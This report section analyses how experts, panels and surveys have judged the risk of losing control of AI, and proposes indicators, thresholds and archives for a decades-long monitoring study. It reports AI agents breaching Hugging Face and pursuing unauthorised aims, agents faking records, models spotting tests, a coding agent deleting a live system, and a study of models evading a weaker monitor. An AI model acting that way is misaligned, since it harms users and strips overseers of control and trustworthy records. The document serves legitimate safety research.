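Experts and superforecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. When FRI checked the 2022 tournament's early forecasts three years later, AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also expected slower progress on several standard tests of language models. The experts' forecasts on these questions were more accurate than the superforecasters'.

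These errors are strong evidence about step 1 of the chain, the arrival of capable systems, but weaker evidence about the later steps. If a sceptic already gave capable systems a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, learning that progress is faster could raise that to at most 100%, which would increase the overall probability by a ninth. Faster progress could also raise the probability of a later step by leaving people less time to regain control, but the two sides dispute the size of that effect. FRI found little relation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

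Nobody has a track record of forecasting the later steps, because no civilisation has lost control of AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and prices that resolved within months or a few years. Skill at such questions probably helps people avoid overconfidence and weigh base rates, but for a new kind of event they must first decide which past events are comparable. Someone who compares AI to earlier technologies will start with a much lower estimate of the risk than someone who compares it to the arrival of a more intelligent species.

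### Who gets asked

Who answers a survey can change the result more than years of news. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a talk at Harvard University, using a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one. Before the talk, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, but this may not explain the whole difference, because they also answered more than two years later and picked from a list of ranges instead of writing in a number.

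Individual estimates in the press are even less representative. In the autumn of 2026, Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania reports that in these interviews Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about one half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade found participants through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Such estimates show that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but their average would not measure what AI researchers in general believe.

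Retelling a forecast can also change its dates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which would end about six years sooner.

AI systems are poor substitutes for human respondents. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. When given four possible causes, the models chose loss of control in 88% of answers. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and AI Impacts' results were probably in the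 training data of many models. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Survey teams now have to worry that experts will ask a chatbot before answering. If enough of them did, experts would seem to agree when they do not.

### Surveys that come close to asking about dystopia

Several surveys include outcomes other than extinction, but they rarely ask for the probability of a lasting dystopia under AI that nobody controls. AI Impacts comes close by separately asking researchers how much concern various scenarios for the next 30 years deserve. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, around 70% of researchers thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers don't measure probability, and the first scenario is not a loss of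 control over AI, because the rulers still control it.

*Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, separated the routes better. They asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios, including a sudden takeover and the slow loss of influence in the first half of Christiano's 2019 essay. No scenario received a much higher probability than the others. The survey shows that specialists took the slow route seriously, but not whether they expected people to survive it.

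The broadest recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which a team at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their views after reading one another's reasons. IDM reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks, including the centralisation of power, a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Their estimate for the centralisation of power stayed above 10% even with cost-effective countermeasures.

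In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Such damage to democracy or privacy comes close to dystopia, but a year-long financial crash could qualify through its losses alone. The experts did not have to say whether the damage would be permanent. Recruitment was also uneven, since the researchers could track invitations for only 163 of the 272 participants.

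Surveys of the public can separate outcomes more simply. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) gives extinction its own question, with a slider from 0% to 100% and a period of "the next decade or two". A dystopia would need the same treatment, along with a definition that respondents could apply without deciding the philosophy first. A suitable set of questions might read:

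1. What is the probability that, at some time before 2100, AI systems will operate outside anyone's effective control on a worldwide scale, with no clear way for people to regain it?
2. Suppose this happens. Divide 100 points among these situations a century later, according to how likely you think each one is:
   - Humanity is extinct.
   - People are alive but cannot change course, and most live badly.
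   - People are alive and most live well, but they cannot change course.
   - People have regained control.
3. How much of the probability in your first answer comes from AI systems taking power against people's wishes, and how much from people handing it over step by step?

The probability of dystopia, as this report defines it, is the first answer multiplied by the share of points given to the two situations in which people cannot change course. Someone who answers 10% and gives those situations 20 and 30 points gets 5%. A reader who does not consider a comfortable life dystopian can leave out the 30 points and get 2%. The century's delay distinguishes a lasting loss from one that people eventually reverse. AI Impacts uses the word "permanent", which each respondent has to interpret.

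Researchers could give half of a sample these questions and the other half AI Impacts' general one, to link the new answers to the existing series. They should also ask separately about human rulers with obedient AI, so that respondents who fear that kind of tyranny do not count it as loss of control. AI Impacts tests its wording by listening to people think aloud as they answer. The same test would be useful here, because respondents may disagree about whether a society has kept control if it could switch off its AI but would starve as a result.

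## Expert panels since 2009 and how their judgement changed

Several expert panels have considered loss of control since 2009, and their language has moved from scepticism to warnings about dangers that have begun to appear. Unlike survey respondents, who answer separately, panel members argue until they can accept a shared text. That text usually gives more reasons than a survey answer but rarely includes a probability, so changes in a panel's judgement are hard to measure.

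### The Asilomar panel

While Eric Horvitz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, it set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), the founding memo of AI100, describes how the panel's three teams studied near-term issues, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical problems. The panel held its final meeting in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975.

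The memo describes the participants as broadly optimistic about AI's value to society. The panel's interim report, which Horvitz and his co-chair Bart Selman published in August 2009, recorded overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would rapidly improve themselves, and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. They also suggested explaining to the public why scientists thought the radical outcomes unlikely. A few weeks before the report came out, the New York Times had covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

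The panel gave no probability or date, so nobody can say whether its scepticism was justified. A member could have accepted the wording whether they put the chance of losing control this century at 5% or at one in a million. The AI systems of 2009 could do little outside narrow tasks, and members who doubted that capable systems would arrive (step 1 of the chain) did not need to decide how people would regain control of them.

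### Horvitz's memo

Five years later, Horvitz included loss of control among 18 topics for AI100 to study, despite the earlier panel's scepticism. His memo mentions two speculative trajectories, a "slow, insidious course of refinement" and a faster evolution towards superintelligence. Both end with machines too powerful to control, so even the slow one is not quite gradual disempowerment. Under other headings, he raises some parts of gradual disempowerment, such as the replacement of human work and the use of AI to influence voters, but does not connect them to loss of control.

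Horvitz asks whether dystopic outcomes are possible, how they might arise, and what people could do to make them less likely. He says studies could reduce anxiety by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by offering guidance on preventing them. He leaves out a third possible finding, that an outcome is feasible and nobody yet knows how to prevent it.

Horvitz also treats public fear as a subject of study in the memo. He asks what causes fears of superintelligence, and whether anxiety about loss of control could slow or stop valuable research. He expected that delays in putting useful AI into practice would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. These were reasonable questions in 2014, but researchers who set out to calm people have to be careful not to accept reassuring evidence too easily.

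Showing that loss of control is infeasible would be very hard. A study would have to rule out at least one of the steps that lead to it, and no known law of physics keeps machines below human ability. A record of harmless systems would not be enough either, because the next system might be more capable or have different aims.

Mathematics offers no general guarantee of control. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in general. For any program, someone could write a new one that runs it in a harmless simulation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the original finishes,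 so a procedure that could detect harm in every program could also solve the halting problem. The result still leaves plenty of room for practical safety, because engineers can build restricted kinds of systems that they can check, or refuse to run any program they cannot check.

### How AI100 works

A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees AI100. Its current chair is Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto. Every five years the committee recruits a Study Panel, which spends about a year assessing AI and its effects on society. According to AI100, each panel gives new answers to the same standing questions.

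The first panel's brief was to consider how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The practice of answering standing questions began with the second report, in 2021. That panel answered 12, on subjects such as the most important advances in AI and the prospects for more general systems. One was about the most pressing dangers, but none was specifically about loss of control. A panel therefore has to discuss loss of control only if its members rank it among the most pressing dangers. If they leave it out, readers cannot tell whether they consider it impossible, distant or less urgent than other dangers such as fraud.

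### What the three AI100 reports say

The computer scientists Peter Stone, Michael Littman and Michael Wooldridge chaired the 2016, 2021 and 2026 panels respectively. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) covers the latest report, which Stanford published on 10 November.

| Report | Quotation | What the quoted words are about |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) | "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" | Whether a catastrophe is close |
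| *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) | "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning" | How much a loss of control would matter as AI systems become more capable and more widely used |
| *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) | "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" | Whether early signs have appeared |

The tone changes a great deal, but a person could agree with all three statements. In 2016 AI was not about to threaten humankind. Losing control of an AI system matters more when hospitals and power grids depend on it. Early signs of a danger can appear long before it becomes large. None of the quotations includes a probability.

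The 2016 panel also made the bolder claim that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Saying that they were probably impossible came close to the demonstration of infeasibility that Horvitz had hoped for, but the panel gave no argument that could support so strong a claim. It added that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals, or was likely to do so soon. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are hard to judge against that forecast. They pursued unauthorised aims for days, but those aims came from a test, and OpenAI could end them by stopping the agents.

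In its answer on dangers, the 2021 panel gave less space to loss of control than to excessive faith in technical solutions, the use of statistics in criminal justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine, and it said little about loss of control overall. Stanford HAI's announcement of the panel's report, *The latest chapter in a 100-year study*, also focused on everyday applications and on how people were abusing the technology.

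By 2026 the panel had an actual case to discuss, the Hugging Face breach, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The panel also discussed Anthropic's decision in April to hold back the public release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The summary of the 2026 report remains cautious. In Smith's list of 12 takeaways, cybersecurity is a major area for the abuse of AI and "a possible area" in which powerful systems might themselves cause harm. According to the takeaway about science fiction, existing ethical concerns also need ever more attention. These statements concern the first two steps of the chain and do not imply that people would fail to regain control or that a lasting dystopia would follow.

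The panel comes closest to describing gradual disempowerment when it discusses public participation. It found that AI is reshaping billions of lives, although the public has had little say in its development. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) links to a Financial Times article headed "The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'" and summarises the panel's argument that deploying AI is a collective choice rather than technologically inevitable. The warning concerns who decides how society uses AI. If a few companies decide, the public lacks power even when those companies fully control their systems.

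### Panels that report more often

The *International AI Safety Report* comes out much more often than the AI100 reports. Governments commissioned it after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared between the full editions.

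The January 2025 edition reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. Experts disagreed about the following several years. Some considered a loss of control implausible, some likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because it would be so severe. The October 2025 update added evidence that models were becoming better at recognising when they were being tested, and the November update focused on safeguards.

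Before the 2026 edition came out, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article mentions early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's recognition of the circumstances it is operating in). But the report's description of expert opinion hardly changed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that experts still differ greatly on how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible.

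The repeated statement that opinions vary greatly is accurate but shows little about how they are changing. Suppose that ten experts give probabilities from 0.1% to 50%, with a median of 2%. A year later the two at the extremes have not moved, but most of the others have become more worried and the median is 15%. Opinions still vary greatly, so the sentence in the report could stay the same unless the sceptics or the most worried experts disappeared. The report is therefore much better at recording new evidence than changes in how experts judge the overall risk.

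The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July 2026. According to its subtitle, it assesses "opportunities, risks and impacts", which makes its scope closer to that of AI100 than to that of Bengio's report, which concentrates on risks.

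In September the UN panel presented a report to the General Assembly. Its definition of loss of control leaves out how hard it would be to regain control. Hindustan Times quotes panel member Qinghua Lu calling for safeguards that cover both the AI and the system around it and stay effective as agents become more capable.

More events count as a loss of control under this broad definition. The July events met it, but they fall outside the definition in Bengio's 2026 report because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. Much of the difference between the two panels' conclusions comes from their definitions, so comparing them directly could exaggerate how far expert opinion shifted between February and September. The UN's definition suits a count of incidents, while Bengio's is closer to the permanent loss of control that could lead to a dystopia.

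### What the panels got right and wrong

The panels have overestimated some advances and underestimated others. In 2016 the AI100 panel expected autonomous transport to become commonplace soon, but five years later driverless taxis still served the public in only a few places. The same panel noticed that language research was moving towards systems that could hold a conversation, but it did not expect such systems to become the centre of the field within seven years.

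The 2021 panel made a more serious error. It thought AI would struggle to develop common-sense reasoning, but language models such as ChatGPT proved it wrong, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese press report. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the panel published. Wooldridge told reporters that nobody had foreseen how successful large language models would be or how quickly they would spread.

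"Nobody" is too strong. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, more than a year before the 2021 report. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues had also shown that models improve in a regular way as they grow. If developers have enough data and computing power, the error L that a model makes in predicting text falls with its number of parameters N roughly as

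L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore cuts the error by about 5%. Some researchers took this as a reason to expect rapid progress from larger models. But the formula predicts only how well a model guesses the next piece of text, and it contains nothing about common sense or about how many people would want to use the result. The 2021 panel could have accepted the curve and still missed ChatGPT.

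According to Stanford HAI, Wooldridge returned to the 2021 predictions in a talk on the 2026 report and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. Horvitz had called for this kind of review in the 2014 memo, where the questions to study included how well people had predicted AI's progress. Few forecasters revisit their mistakes in public, so the review is one of the best features of the series.

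The 2021 panel did better on misuse, warning that disinformation could threaten democracy. Infobae reports that fake intimate images made without consent rose 1,600% between 2023 and 2025, and that criminals use cloned voices for fraud and extortion. The 2026 panel also cites an FBI figure of almost $21 billion in American losses from internet crime in 2025, up 26% in a year, and attributes much of the rise to AI. People were already committing these crimes in 2021, so the panel only had to foresee that better tools would make them easier. ChatGPT's success was harder to predict because it required a jump in what the tools could do.

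Wooldridge's panel has made a similar prediction about scaling. It says developers are running short of good training data and affordable computing power, and that progress will depend more on efficient algorithms and on models that reason before they answer. By the panel's figures, training a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021 and costs about $500 million in 2026. Another hundredfold rise would bring the cost to $50 billion by 2031, so the forecast is plausible. But the panel also says the next five years should surprise people just as much if the current pace continues. To learn much from the 2031 report, readers would need to know how likely the 2026 panel thought each outcome was.

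A report written by many people can also contradict itself. One chapter of the 2026 report finds no sign of AI's impact in economic figures beyond investment and company valuations, Infobae notes, while another cites American productivity in 2025 as an early sign of that impact. Quoting only one of these chapters could make the panel seem more confident than it was.

AI100 publishes a report only every five years, so errors go uncorrected for longer. Its readers waited almost four years after ChatGPT's release for the next panel's assessment. On average, the latest report in a five-year series is two and a half years old, compared with six months for an annual one. METR's original study found that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold between one AI100 report and the next. The 2026 panel admits that its report will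 be out of date by the time people read it.

Annual reports can also miss important events. The February 2026 edition of Bengio's report came out five months before the Hugging Face breach. AI100 included the breach only because it happened to be published later.

### Why the judgement changed

The panels may have become more worried because of new evidence, because their members changed, or because general opinion had shifted. The changes in membership are the easiest to document. Only Julie Shah of MIT served on both the 2016 and 2021 AI100 panels. At least five members of the 2016 panel, including Stone, had taken part in the earlier Asilomar panel, which may help explain why the two sounded so similar.

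The 2016 members included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, both well-known critics of fears about superintelligence. Their views were not unusual among senior researchers at the time. In September 2016 Etzioni published a poll of 80 AAAI fellows, in which 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. A different group of eminent researchers would probably have reached much the same conclusion.

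The Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world* identifies Iyad Rahwan, co-author of the containment proof, as a member of the 2026 panel. He also worked on the experiment, cited by the panel, in which people acted less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. Members know their own research best, so a change of membership can alter which evidence a report includes even if nobody's opinion of the risk has changed. But the new panel's chair, Wooldridge, had been sceptical about a runaway superintelligence in his 2020 book *The Road to Conscious Machines*, so the panel was not made up only of people who already feared a takeover.

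Following the same people over time removes the effect of changes in panel membership. Bengio used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but in 2023 he shortened his estimate to between five and 20 years after seeing what ChatGPT and its successor could do. He changed his mind before most of the experiments and all of the 2026 incidents, so he was mainly responding to capabilities. But he represents the whole field poorly, because journalists give far more attention to a famous scientist who becomes alarmed than to one whose views stay the same.

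Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University is a less dramatic case. He took part in the Asilomar panel, and in 2015 he wrote with Horvitz that computer scientists should keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk to be very small and distant. In a conversation that AIhub (2026) published after the Hugging Face breach, he said the models should count as rogue AI "in some sense". He compared them with programs that damage a user's files before anyone can stop them, and with old computer viruses that persist on the internet. Dietterich accepts that control was lost, but his comparisons suggest that he sees this as an extension of familiar software problems.

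Prevailing opinion has probably affected the panels too, in both directions. The 2009 and 2016 panels worked at a time when popular books and films often featured hostile machines, and both responded with reassurance. The 2016 panel contrasted its conclusion with the "more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. By November 2026 the leaders of major AI companies were calling for a slower pace, so a panel that dismissed the danger would have looked out of touch. If social pressure made the latest report sound more alarmed than its evidence justified, similar pressure could have made the early ones sound too calm.

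In a Pew survey cited by Infobae, 56% of experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Panels of AI specialists therefore draw on a group that is more hopeful about AI than the public, so their warnings are less likely to simply repeat public fears.

New evidence explains the pattern better than a general rise in alarm alone, which would probably have changed the panels' statements on every step. Their statements have changed most on what AI systems can do and how they sometimes escape human direction, which is mostly what experiments and incidents have shown. There is still little evidence about whether people could regain control of much more capable systems, and the experts in Bengio's report remain as divided on that question as before.

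Agreement among the three panels adds less than it seems to, because they rely on many of the same tests and incidents. Statisticians can estimate how much independent information n equally reliable judgements contain as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ were 0.8, three panels would provide about as much information as 1.15 independent ones.

Horvitz wanted AI100's public archive to contain deliberations as well as finished reports. A record of each member's views at the start and end of a panel's year of work would show which arguments or events had changed their minds. The published reports cannot show this because they give only the agreed text.

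## How to design a study that runs for decades

In a long-horizon study, researchers ask the same questions at intervals over decades and keep their records comparable. The panels since 2009 have not studied loss of control in this way, because their members, definitions and wording changed between reports. To do better, a research team would have to decide before its first measurement which hypotheses to test, what to measure, which readings count as a warning, how often to measure, what to store, and how to replace a measure while keeping new results comparable with old ones.

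### Why waiting for a catastrophe teaches little

The simplest design would be to wait and see whether people lose control. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is a constant p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for the survival of regimes. The highest value of p that still gives such a quiet period a 5% chance is known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

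After 20 years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability is about 14%, and after 100 years it is about 3%. At 3% a year, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within 23 years, so even a century without one could not rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take almost 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

In practice, quiet years provide even less evidence, because p is likely to change as AI systems become more capable. A catastrophe might also kill the researchers or stop them from publishing, in which case the only reports anyone could read would come from worlds where no catastrophe had happened.

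A study therefore has to count precursors, which happen often enough to show a trend. If researchers recorded 100 unauthorised actions by agents in one year, and neither the agents nor the amount of use changed, the next year's count would usually fall between about 70 and 130, so a doubling would be obvious.

Precursors are useful only if they are connected to the larger event. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested a small part of that connection. They gave 13 models 29 tests of three factors, which were misaligned motives such as power-seeking, harmful capabilities such as hacking, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three factor scores, reasoning that a system is dangerous only if it has all three. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases in which an agent pursued a harmful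 aim and a weaker model, GPT-4.1, checked the record afterwards. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved its aim and GPT-4.1 missed it. Across the 13 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate.

The 95% interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95, because it rests on only 13 models. Five of them belong to the same family, Alibaba's Qwen. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the team looked at individual scenarios instead of each model's average. The team also built the scenarios from the same kinds of behaviour that the score measures, so some agreement was likely anyway. The result suggests that simple tests can predict failures in more elaborate ones. A long study could check whether models' scores at release also predict the incidents they cause over the following two years.

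### Hypotheses and indicators

Each of the five steps needs a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. "AI is becoming more dangerous" is too vague, because almost any news can be made to fit it. A 20-year study might test these:

1. The length of task that agents can complete keeps growing at close to its present pace, even when people judge the work.
2. As agents become more capable, they exceed their limits more often per hour of use, or people check their decisions less.
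3. Stopping or replacing an AI system takes longer and costs more each year.
4. Where people can no longer overrule AI systems, they live worse or lose their say in public decisions.
5. People who try to take back powers they have handed to AI usually fail.

The second hypothesis has two parts because takeover and gradual disempowerment would show up in different data. The table shows how to measure all five hypotheses. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to debate them before starting the study.

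| Step | Indicator | Reading that would raise concern | Reading that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems exist | Length of task agents complete with 80% success, with people judging the work | Doubles at least once a year for three years | Grows by less than 10% a year for three years while spending on AI rises |
| 2. They escape direction | Unauthorised actions per million hours of agent use, among agents with similar permissions | Rises two years running | Halves while agents become more capable |
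| 2. People hand them power | Share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch in AI recommendations | Falls below 50% | Stays above 90% as the workload grows |
| 3. People fail to regain control | Time from first unauthorised action to a complete stop, in incidents and surprise drills | Lengthens two years running, or a drill fails outright | Shortens while agents become more capable |
| 3. People fail to regain control | Share of essential services that can run for a week without AI | Falls by 10 percentage points in five years | Holds steady as AI use spreads |
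| 4. The result is dystopian | Share of votes, court rulings and official orders against AI-run services that take effect within a year | Falls below 80% | Stays near 100% as more services use AI |
| 4. The result is dystopian | Health, real income and civil liberties in the places that depend most on AI | Worsen compared with similar places | Keep pace or improve |
| 5. It lasts | Share of attempts to take back a delegated power that succeed within five years | Falls below 50% | Stays above 80%, including for powers delegated long ago |

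Researchers could study steps 4 and 5 before a catastrophe by looking at places where people have lost control locally. A city might find that it can no longer run its benefits office without AI, or a hospital might be unable to return to human diagnosis. Such cases are recoverable as long as other cities and hospitals keep the skill. Researchers could record what happens to the people involved and how often they reverse the change.

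The drills and trial withdrawals in step 3 matter because oversight can decay without visible failures. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, explains that organisations grow complacent when nothing has failed, and that operators' understanding of a system goes out of date as the system changes. Audits and records of changes can reveal this decay before an accident. A missing audit is also a warning, so researchers should record it as a poor result rather than leave a blank.

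*Signals in the Noise* recommends monitoring how people respond to agents as well as what the agents do. As agents prove useful, operators check their output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was supposed to fix a routine bug instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The paper treats the agent as working as designed, so a count of rebellious AI might omit this case, while a record of how long people took to restore the service would include it.

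*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, suggests further precursors. For takeover, it recommends tracking whether agents can replicate, resist shutdown and improve the software around them. For AI companies' own research, it proposes measuring how staff divide work with AI, how often AI subverts that work, and whether automated safety research keeps up with automated capabilities research. It adds that even basic measures of this kind still need development, so a study starting now would have to develop some of them as it went.

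### How much one indicator is worth

An indicator's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it would appear in a world heading for a lasting dystopia divided by how often it would appear in one that is not. Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability that the world is heading for dystopia, and an indicator would appear in 80% of such worlds and 40% of others. Its likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing it raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 9.5%. Even though the indicator would appear in most worlds heading for dystopia, seeing it would still leave a better than 90% chance that this world is not.

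If the indicator had not appeared, the 5% probability of a bad world would have fallen to about 1.7%, because the indicator is absent from 20% of bad worlds and 60% of good ones. In this example, the indicator's absence is stronger evidence than its presence. Reports should therefore give as much space to the absence of a warning sign as to its presence.

Three independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would together raise the 5% to about 30%. But if all three rise whenever a developer releases a better model, they are nearly one indicator measured three times. One indicator that rarely appears in good worlds can raise the estimate more than several weak ones, as with the trial withdrawals of AI considered earlier.

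Nobody has observed both good and bad worlds, so these frequencies have to come from judgement. Before any data arrive, the team could ask both sceptics and worried experts to write down how likely each reading would be if their own view were right and if it were wrong. The best indicators are those that both camps expect to differ greatly between good and bad worlds. Recording the estimates early also makes it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome result.

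### Thresholds fixed in advance

Intelligence services have long decided in advance which signs of an attack to look for. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted this Cold War method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They list seven indicators, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and set out a scale of warning levels. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. At Level 2, they also appear sporadically in real use, and at Level 3 they form consistent patterns. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

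In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute soon applied the scale to the incidents of summer 2026 and placed them at Level 2. It also said the incidents involved five of the seven indicators, and its description of Level 3 includes two or more indicators occurring together in one system or context. Another analyst could reasonably have chosen Level 3. Words such as "sporadic" and "widespread" leave room for that disagreement, and over 20 years successive teams would probably read them differently.

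The scale also doesn't adjust for how much people use AI, so the warning level could rise even if each agent became safer. A long study needs numerical thresholds, with those for incidents expressed as rates. It should track total harm separately, because many agents that each fail rarely can together do serious harm to a society.

Thresholds also have to allow for false alarms. Suppose each of the eight indicators in the table has a 5% chance per year of crossing its threshold by luck. At least one would cross in about a third of years, and readers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. If an alarm required the same indicator to cross its threshold two years in a row, and the errors were independent, the study would expect less than one false alarm in 20 years. Some events should be reported at once after a single case, such as an agent that keeps running after a properly conducted shutdown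 drill.

### How often to measure

The right interval between measurements depends on how fast the quantity changes. AI100 reports come 60 months apart. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months doubles 15 times and grows about 33,000-fold. One that doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizon did in the original study, doubles between eight and nine times. At the faster pace, the quantity would double three times even between yearly measurements.

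The interval also determines how early a threshold has to be. If a quantity crosses its threshold just after a reading, it goes on growing until the next reading and then until somebody acts. In the worst case it grows by a factor of

2^((I + R)/T)

where I is the interval between readings and R is the time needed to respond. With yearly readings, a six-month response and a doubling time of four months, the factor is about 23. Requiring a second reading for confirmation adds another interval and raises it to about 180. With readings every three months, confirmation included, it is 8. A team that measured yearly would have to sound the alarm when the quantity was less than a hundredth of the dangerous level, and many people would find that hard to take seriously.

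Precursors can also provide less than a year's warning. The Singapore Consensus describes an analysis of posts on the r/ChatGPT forum, where discussion of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply almost six months before major news outlets covered the problem. A yearly survey could easily have missed the rise until after that coverage.

It makes sense to measure capabilities and unauthorised actions every three months, with an extra round whenever a developer releases a much stronger model. Once a year is enough for measuring living standards and for planned withdrawals of AI from essential services, which are disruptive. Drills should happen at random times, because staff who know the date can prepare.

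### The archive and the rule for revising measures

A measurement from 2026 will be of little use in 2046 unless researchers can tell how it was made. The Singapore Consensus recommends that every test report document the system version, the environment, the task, the methods used to bring out the model's abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link the result to a real risk. A long study should also store the raw transcripts, since later researchers may want to look for behaviour that the original researchers didn't think to count.

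The study should also preserve the models, together with the software that turned them into agents. A developer can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so researchers who retest a chatbot in ten years may be testing a different model. Developers of closed models would have to deposit copies. These copies would attract thieves, which is a reason to store them offline and to let researchers run them only in isolated facilities.

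The study also needs a record of how people perform without AI. Measuring a model's time horizon requires timing skilled people, and by 2046 few professionals may still work without AI. The team should pay people now to complete tasks far too hard for today's models, and record how they do it.

AI systems may well maintain the study's archive one day, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents experimented with faking records. Keeping copies in several countries would help guard against tampering. So would publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it.

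Over decades every measure will need changes, so the team should agree at the start on a rule for revising them. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they track consumer prices, because people stop buying typewriters and start buying phones. The agencies price the old and new baskets of goods for the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. An AI study could run old and new tests together for at least two rounds. If the same models score 12 hours on the old test and 9 hours on the new one during the overlap, a later score of 30 hours on the new test would correspond to 40 hours on the old scale.

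Each link between one test and the next adds some error. If the team replaced its tests every two years and each link was off by about 15%, ten links would leave an uncertainty of roughly 50% after 20 years. Preserved models can shorten the chain. A model from 2034 could take both the 2030 test and the 2040 one, which would connect them directly. The study would need models from many years, since one from 2026 would probably fail every task in a 2046 test and so provide no comparison.

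The people who approve a revision should not know whether it would make the latest reading look better or worse. The team should also publish the old series alongside the new one and never overwrite a past result.

### When tests stop working

Tests of AI saturate, meaning that models reach the top score and the test can no longer show improvement. If a team waits until then to replace a test, there will be no period when both the old and new tests can measure progress. The team could start building a replacement when the best model passes half the tasks, and always include some tasks that no model can do yet. It also has to keep part of each test secret, because published questions tend to end up in training data.

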